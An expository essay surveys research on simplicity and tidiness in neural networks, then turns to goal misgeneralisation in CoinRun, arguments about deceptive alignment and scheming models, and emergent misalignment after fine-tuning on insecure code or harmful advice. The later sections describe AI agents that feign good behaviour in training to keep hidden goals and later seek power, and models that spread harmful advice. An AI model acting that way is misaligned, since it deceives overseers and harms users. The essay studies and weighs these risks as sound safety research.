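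Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained networks were organised in a way that single units don't reveal, with each feature spread over a combination of units. They drew the combinations that varied most across the picture, which looked only slightly more organised than the single units. The researchers also changed groups of weights in random directions, and the evolved network produced sensible variations while the trained one didn't. Networks that used only ReLU units had the same irregular patterns.

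This is good evidence that the networks for these three pictures differ internally, but the cause of the difference is less clear. The target pictures came from the evolved networks, so a tidy solution was certain to exist for each in the chosen layout. The evolved networks had also grown from smaller ones, guided by people who may have liked symmetrical pictures. Gradient descent may not be the main cause. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley, who used NEAT to evolve networks towards a fixed Picbreeder picture without human guidance. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals.

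The experiment didn't test generalisation, because the training pixels covered the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that fractured, entangled representations make large models worse at generalising where data are scarce, at creative work and at learning new things. Their results are most relevant to the conjecture about learning, because further training also changes the weights.

The evidence offered for large models is mostly inconsistent behaviour. For example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three tries, but got the same sum wrong each time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Separate mechanisms for adding different things would explain the error, but so would a single mechanism that sometimes receives the wrong numbers.

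Kumar and colleagues also distinguish a tidy representation from a short description. The shortest network that draws a skull might have no weight that opens the mouth, because a single picture does not show which parts should move. A result about tidiness therefore does not necessarily apply to description length.

### Attempts to produce tidy networks

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated the picture-breeding experiment with AI models instead of people choosing the parents. Changing the weights of the resulting skull network usually produced another skull, but no weights corresponded to features such as a mouth opening. This places the network between the evolved and trained ones, although it drew a different skull and the comparison still involves networks produced by different methods, NEAT and gradient descent.

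Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, based a score on the experiment with weights. They added a fixed amount to each nonzero weight in turn and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. The score is the share of weights for which the answer was yes. They then pruned networks by removing units that behaved much like another unit in the same layer. With the same number of remaining weights, networks pruned by three standard methods scored zero on all three pictures, while theirs scored at least 5%. The score also peaked at a different depth for each picture.

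These results suggest that it matters which connections remain, not only how many. But the score, like ordinary sharpness, can differ between networks that compute the same function. Some units in these networks pass on their sum unchanged, so rescaling the weights into and out of such a unit can leave the picture the same while making it more sensitive to a fixed change in one weight. A weight that has no effect on the picture also passes the test.

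In Do and colleagues' theory, nearly all solutions are tidy when the network has the right width and depth, so training is almost certain to find one. Their own formula doesn't support this. For a task with seven reusable parts that take two inputs each, the ideal network has three layers of 14 units, and the formula then gives a share of tidy solutions of at most about two in a billion.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a penalty for irregular activity to training. A second network, an autoencoder, compresses the main network's activity through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. Training penalises the main network for whatever the autoencoder can't reconstruct, which encourages regular patterns. The autoencoder learns only from the activity it already reconstructs best, because otherwise it might adapt to the irregular patterns instead of discouraging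 them.

Networks trained this way to draw the butterfly had more symmetrical units, though not with every random seed, and drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Sheppard and colleagues then trained transformers on half of the 9,312 problems in division modulo 97 and tested them on the rest. With weight decay alone, the median network took 98,000 steps to reach 99% test accuracy. Adding the most effective version of the penalty, which applied to the transformer's attention weights, reduced this to 8,000. Without weight decay, the penalty reduced the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, although two of the eight networks with the penalty didn't generalise within four million steps.

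This is the best evidence so far that encouraging regular representations can help a network generalise. It also complicates Mehendale and Chopra's conclusion that compression is only a sign of grokking. They imposed a strict limit on rank, whereas the autoencoder's penalty is a soft preference. But part of the benefit may come from the narrow layer alone. In another version of the penalty, an autoencoder with fixed random weights reduced the median to 33,000 steps, while one that learned reduced it to 13,000.

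The test problems also came from the same source as the training problems, and the networks without the penalty eventually generalised. The penalty therefore sped up in-distribution generalisation. This doesn't show that two networks with equal loss would behave differently under changed conditions.

### Heuristics and algorithms in language models

In *Arithmetic without algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) examined how several language models do arithmetic. They altered activity inside the models to find the parts that affect the answer, then studied individual units. Most of the important units followed simple rules of thumb, such as responding when a number or the answer falls within a certain range. One unit might favour answers from 150 to 159, and another answers ending in 8. Together they identify 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, which neither could do alone. Combinations of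 such rules accounted for most of the models' accuracy, even early in training.

A collection of heuristics can be reliable. Kumar and colleagues mention a study of Anthropic's Claude, which adds 36 and 59 partly by using a rule that a number near 40 plus a number near 50 is about 92. If another rule establishes that the answer ends in 5, the nearest candidate is 95, which is correct. Combining the rules this way works for any pair of numbers as long as the estimate is off by less than five. It would fail on larger numbers if the estimate became less precise, while the method taught in schools would still work.

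Kumar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues in which language models did much better on familiar versions of a task, such as arithmetic in base 10, than on unusual ones, such as base 9. Heuristics tuned to base 10 could explain this, but so could a lack of practice in base 9, which would hurt a model with a tidy mechanism too. To connect Wu's results to the mechanism Nikankin's study identified, someone would have to take models that differ in mechanism but do equally well on familiar problems, and compare how they do on unusual ones.

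In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that researchers have exaggerated how disorganised networks are. In an early image classifier, almost no units in the last layer had a recognisable function, but with ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% did. Preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B suggested that, counting the two directions of a unit's output separately, about 90% of units have one main function and another 7% or so have two related functions.

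These figures contradict Kumar and colleagues less than they seem to, because each unit can have a clear function even if the network as a whole is fractured. Kumar and colleagues describe a transformer trained on the board game Othello that keeps track of the board with many narrow rules. One applies only when a player has just moved to square A4 and squares B4 and C4 are occupied. That rule is easy to understand, but a network that wasn't fractured would have one rule for the whole board.

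Similarly, a network can be factored without being unified. If its data depend on five independent things, each with three possible states, a network can keep track of the probabilities of all 243 combinations with ten numbers, two for each thing. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that transformers represent independent things separately in this way. But a network could keep addition separate from everything else and still have several mechanisms for addition.

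### Transformers with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. To make the mechanisms easier to understand, they forced most of the weights to be zero throughout training, instead of pruning a finished model. They then removed everything a particular task didn't need. One task was to end quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. In the remaining circuit, one unit detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention step copies this information to the end of the text.

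The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary text. But at a given size, models with more zero weights were worse at predicting text. Increasing model size improved this trade-off, although Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is tiny by current standards.

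A small circuit can still be incorrect. For example, a circuit that always copied the most recent quotation mark would be very easy to understand, but it would fail on "it's", where the apostrophe looks like a single quotation mark. Someone could predict this failure by reading the circuit, which is useful for safety but different from generalising well.

### Why tidiness is hard to measure

Researchers have measured tidiness by the symmetry of units' pictures, the effect of changing weights, how well an autoencoder reconstructs a network's activity, the size of circuits and the share of units with a single function. These measures can disagree. For example, the transformer that learned modular addition performs the same calculation at five frequencies, which might count as fractured by Kumar and colleagues' definition. Yet the network needs this repetition to separate the right answer from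 close alternatives, and it adds almost every pair correctly. Cammarata also warns against taking any single score for cleanliness too seriously.

The symmetry of a picture is easy to see, but for most of what a language model does, nobody knows the ideal mechanism or can fully describe the one the model uses. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team has shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Partial explanations can still be useful, but they may miss a second mechanism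 that takes over when conditions change.

### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could run an easy first test on the existing skull networks. They could widen the mouth in the target picture, train both networks on the left half only, and see which one also widens the mouth on the right. They would need to repeat this with several trained networks and several changes, including some that should affect only one side.

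A fuller experiment would use networks that draw many faces, with inputs for eye size, mouth width and colour as well as the position of the pixel:

1. Train several hundred networks with the same layout on faces that leave out some combinations, such as large eyes with a wide mouth. Encourage tidiness in some of them with a penalty, and in others by teaching simple symmetrical shapes first.
2. Keep only networks with nearly the same training loss and nearly the same loss on new faces from the training source.
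3. Score their tidiness with several measures chosen in advance, without using any faces from the changed conditions.
4. Test them on the missing combinations, and separately on faces that break the old regularities, such as lopsided ones, after giving every network the same few examples.

The second step matters because a tidy network that also fits the training data better could do well for that reason alone. D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that enough variation would remain, since their networks did about equally well on held-out data but performed differently under changed conditions.

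Researchers should also compare networks trained by the same method. A penalty might improve performance on the missing combinations for reasons unrelated to tidiness, just as a learning rate can affect both sharpness and generalisation. If the tidier networks did better on the missing combinations within each method, and by several measures, that would be strong evidence that tidiness helps. If they did worse on the lopsided faces, the benefit would depend on the old regularities still holding.

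Gao and colleagues' approach offers a starting point for language models because it can produce sparse and dense models with the same loss on ordinary text. Testing such pairs on unusual code would show whether the sparse models' smaller circuits make them more reliable or only easier to read.

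## What simplicity suggests about the goals a model learns

When a network learns to act, several goals may fit its training equally well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent rewarded for reaching a door in a maze. If every door in training is red, an agent that tries to reach doors and an agent that tries to reach red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the two agents would go to different places.

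AI safety researchers worry about such cases because an agent with the wrong goal may pursue it competently. Nobody can test an agent in every situation, so researchers try to predict which of the goals that fit the training data it would learn. The measured tendency of networks to learn simple functions is one of the few clues they have.

### Agents that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained the agent with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to increase a reward, and only the coin gave a reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles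 but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's abilities carry over to the new conditions but its goal is wrong.

An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the agent's skill at avoiding hazards.

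The agent might have learned to go right or to go to the wall behind the coin. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin, so it isn't obvious what "the agent's goal" was.

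"Go right" is plausibly simpler than "go to the coin", because it doesn't require recognising a coin. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it was easier to learn, but they didn't measure its complexity. In another test, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Colour may be simpler than shape for this network, but that explanation is post hoc.

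Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough to make the agent seek it anywhere. A rule of seeking the coin only in that last part would have fitted the training levels just as well, so the preference for simple rules probably helped here.

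### Why a scheming model might be simple

Contrary data can correct a wrong goal only if the goal affects behaviour during training. Hubinger and colleagues describe a case, which they call deceptive alignment, where the goal wouldn't affect it. In their example, an agent makes five runs on a small grid. Its training rewards reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. Training can change the agent only during the first two runs. If the agent goes to B on the first run, training changes its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on both of the first two runs, it keeps its goal and can reach B on the other three.

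For this to happen, the agent's goal must extend beyond the next change to its weights. The agent must also know what training rewards, and expect the threat of being changed to end. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the word "schemer" for a model that does well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. The simplicity argument for expecting schemers goes roughly as follows:

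1. If doing well in training is a good way to gain power, a great many long-term goals give a model a reason to do well.
2. A model that does well without scheming needs a more specific goal, such as following instructions helpfully and honestly.
3. The simplest of the many long-term goals is therefore probably simpler than the specific one.
4. If training favours simple models, it may favour a schemer.

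Hubinger and colleagues add that a schemer can work out what training rewards by observing its surroundings, whereas a model with the intended goal built in has to store a full description of that goal. But a model whose goal is "do whatever training is meant to reward" could also do without that description, and it wouldn't be scheming.

The fourth step also goes beyond the evidence. The experiments with random weights measured the complexity of a network's whole function, while the argument compares only the goals and rests on the assumption that everything else about the models is equally complex.

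### How many bits a simpler goal saves

Carlsmith agrees that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but thinks these may save very little of the model's capacity. Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to store 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million weights on average, a millionth of the model. A schemer wouldn't save even that much, because it also has to understand honesty to appear honest. It saves only on the weights that specify which stored concept is its goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, 50 bits are enough to pick out any one. At one weight per bit, the schemer saves around 50 weights out of a trillion.

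Whether a saving of 50 bits matters depends on why training favours simplicity, not just on how small the saving is relative to the model. If simpler goals are favoured because they free weights for other uses, saving 50 bits frees too few weights to matter. But if each extra bit halves a model's probability, as it roughly did for functions in the small networks Mingard and colleagues studied, saving 50 bits makes a model about 10^15 times as likely.

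The same arithmetic can count against schemers. A schemer has to work out that it should cooperate with training, watch for chances to stop, and avoid getting caught. If encoding this reasoning takes more than the 50 bits saved by its simpler goal, the schemer is more complex overall. The extra reasoning may also lower its performance. In the two-part code, an extra 0.001 bits of loss per training example would cancel a 50-bit saving after 50,000 examples. Carlsmith guesses that these disadvantages substantially outweigh the benefit of a simpler goal. Hubinger and colleagues are less sure, because looking for opportunities might take little computation compared with a hard task. Nobody has measured the benefit or the disadvantages in a real model.

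Carlsmith also doubts the argument because its predictions seem implausible. If training strongly favoured the simplest long-term goal, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up trying to maximise hydrogen in the universe, just because hydrogen is a simple concept. One could reply that concepts are easier to turn into goals when they matter in training, but then the intended goal would also be easier to adopt.

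### Whether counting goals is evidence

Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation and was trained with standard methods. This estimate depends less on simplicity than on the number of goals that would lead to scheming. His "hazy counting argument" is that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to dismiss it. He doesn't rely on the strict version, which says that most models that do well in training are schemers, so training will probably produce one. That version assumes that training is equally likely to produce any of these models. Even if schemers outnumbered the others by 2^100 to one, training would need to halve the odds of a schemer only 100 times to make them even, and a large run may have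 more than a million steps.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. In an experiment they cite, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost all functions that fit those 992 answers are wrong nearly everywhere else, yet the network did well on new problems. They conclude that we can't infer which outcome gradient descent will find from the number of possible outcomes, and they put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

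A common answer is to count settings of the weights instead of functions. Since random weights favour simple functions, this count doesn't predict overfitting. One commenter on the essay argues that counting and simplicity then amount to the same thing. For example, among programs of 1,000 bits, a rule that takes 100 bits leaves 900 bits free, so 2^900 programs contain it. A rule that takes 150 bits is contained in only 2^850. The shorter rule therefore appears in 2^50 times as many programs, the same advantage a simplicity prior would give it.

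This fixes the form of the argument but does not establish its conclusion, because nobody knows what share of the weight settings that do well in training are schemers. Any other count depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random from the whole circle. The post still treats counting as some evidence, but weaker evidence the less the count reflects how training works.

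The comparison with overfitting also has a weakness. A network that has only memorised its training data fails on new examples from the same source, so an ordinary test exposes it, whereas a schemer, by definition, does well on those examples. Neural networks' success on such examples is therefore strong evidence against counting functions, but weak evidence against schemers.

Belrose and Pope also give more direct reasons. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. They also doubt that networks have a separate "slot" for a goal, and regard goals as descriptions of patterns in behaviour. The mismatch between the CoinRun agent and its critic fits this view. If there is no slot, the estimate of 50 bits has no clear meaning.

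### Bad advice that spreads

When two solutions both fit the training data, experiments on language models provide evidence about which one training tends to produce, though not about scheming. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer coding requests with insecure code. The models then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, a result known as emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that this didn't happen with secure code, or with insecure code presented as educational. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports the same effect from training on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly incorrect advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously incorrect advice.

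The rules "give harmful advice" and "give harmful advice about medicine" fit a set of bad medical advice equally well, but the first may well be simpler because it has one fewer condition. Soligo and colleagues compared a general solution of this kind with a narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the general solution was much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes the finding in similar terms.

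This resembles the explanation of grokking in which training favours the more efficient circuit. In modular addition, the solution that training favoured was also correct, but here the favoured solution spreads the harm.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also looked for a less harmful solution by training one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No run behaved meaningfully better than another without having a clearly higher training loss. This fits the idea that the general solution is hard to avoid, but changing the schedule is a fairly weak way to search for alternatives.

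The general solution does not apply as widely as it first seemed to. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured, before the harmful training, how close a model's internal activity on each of 822 test prompts was to its average activity on the training prompts. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the model's answer tended to be after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer of each model, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice cut misalignment by about half.

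Different kinds of harmful training don't all seem to push a model in the same internal direction, although earlier work had suggested that the directions were nearly the same. In one model, Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, on a scale where 1 means identical, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code.

Askin and colleagues trained models on 12 harmful datasets, which combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task on other topics than to other tasks on the same topic. The models seem to have learned something like "when someone wants advice, give harmful advice", which is broader than "give harmful medical advice" but narrower than "do harm".

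These results are compatible with a preference for simple rules, but they would have been hard to predict from it. Which rule is simple depends on the concepts the model already has. Superficial features can matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once, but most of this effect came from a difference in response length.

As in CoinRun, data that contradict the general rule can help. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that mixing carefully chosen safety data into training greatly reduced the broad misalignment, while the model could still learn the narrow bad behaviour. But the model may not learn the narrow rule that was intended. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that after data mixing and other common fixes, some models showed no misalignment on standard tests but still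 misbehaved when a prompt contained cues associated with the bad examples. This weakens Belrose and Pope's argument about sharp changes in behaviour, since training can evidently produce them. However, these models could learn the cues directly from their training data, so the result isn't evidence of scheming.

A model can therefore generalise widely without generalising well. One that gives harmful advice about money after training on harmful medical advice has generalised more widely than its developers wanted. Wide generalisation can also be useful. When Askin and colleagues retrained their misaligned models on good answers, almost any one of the 12 combinations of topic and task was enough to restore good behaviour on a broad set of prompts. A preference for simple solutions may help explain why both harmful and good behaviour spread, but it doesn't favour good behaviour.
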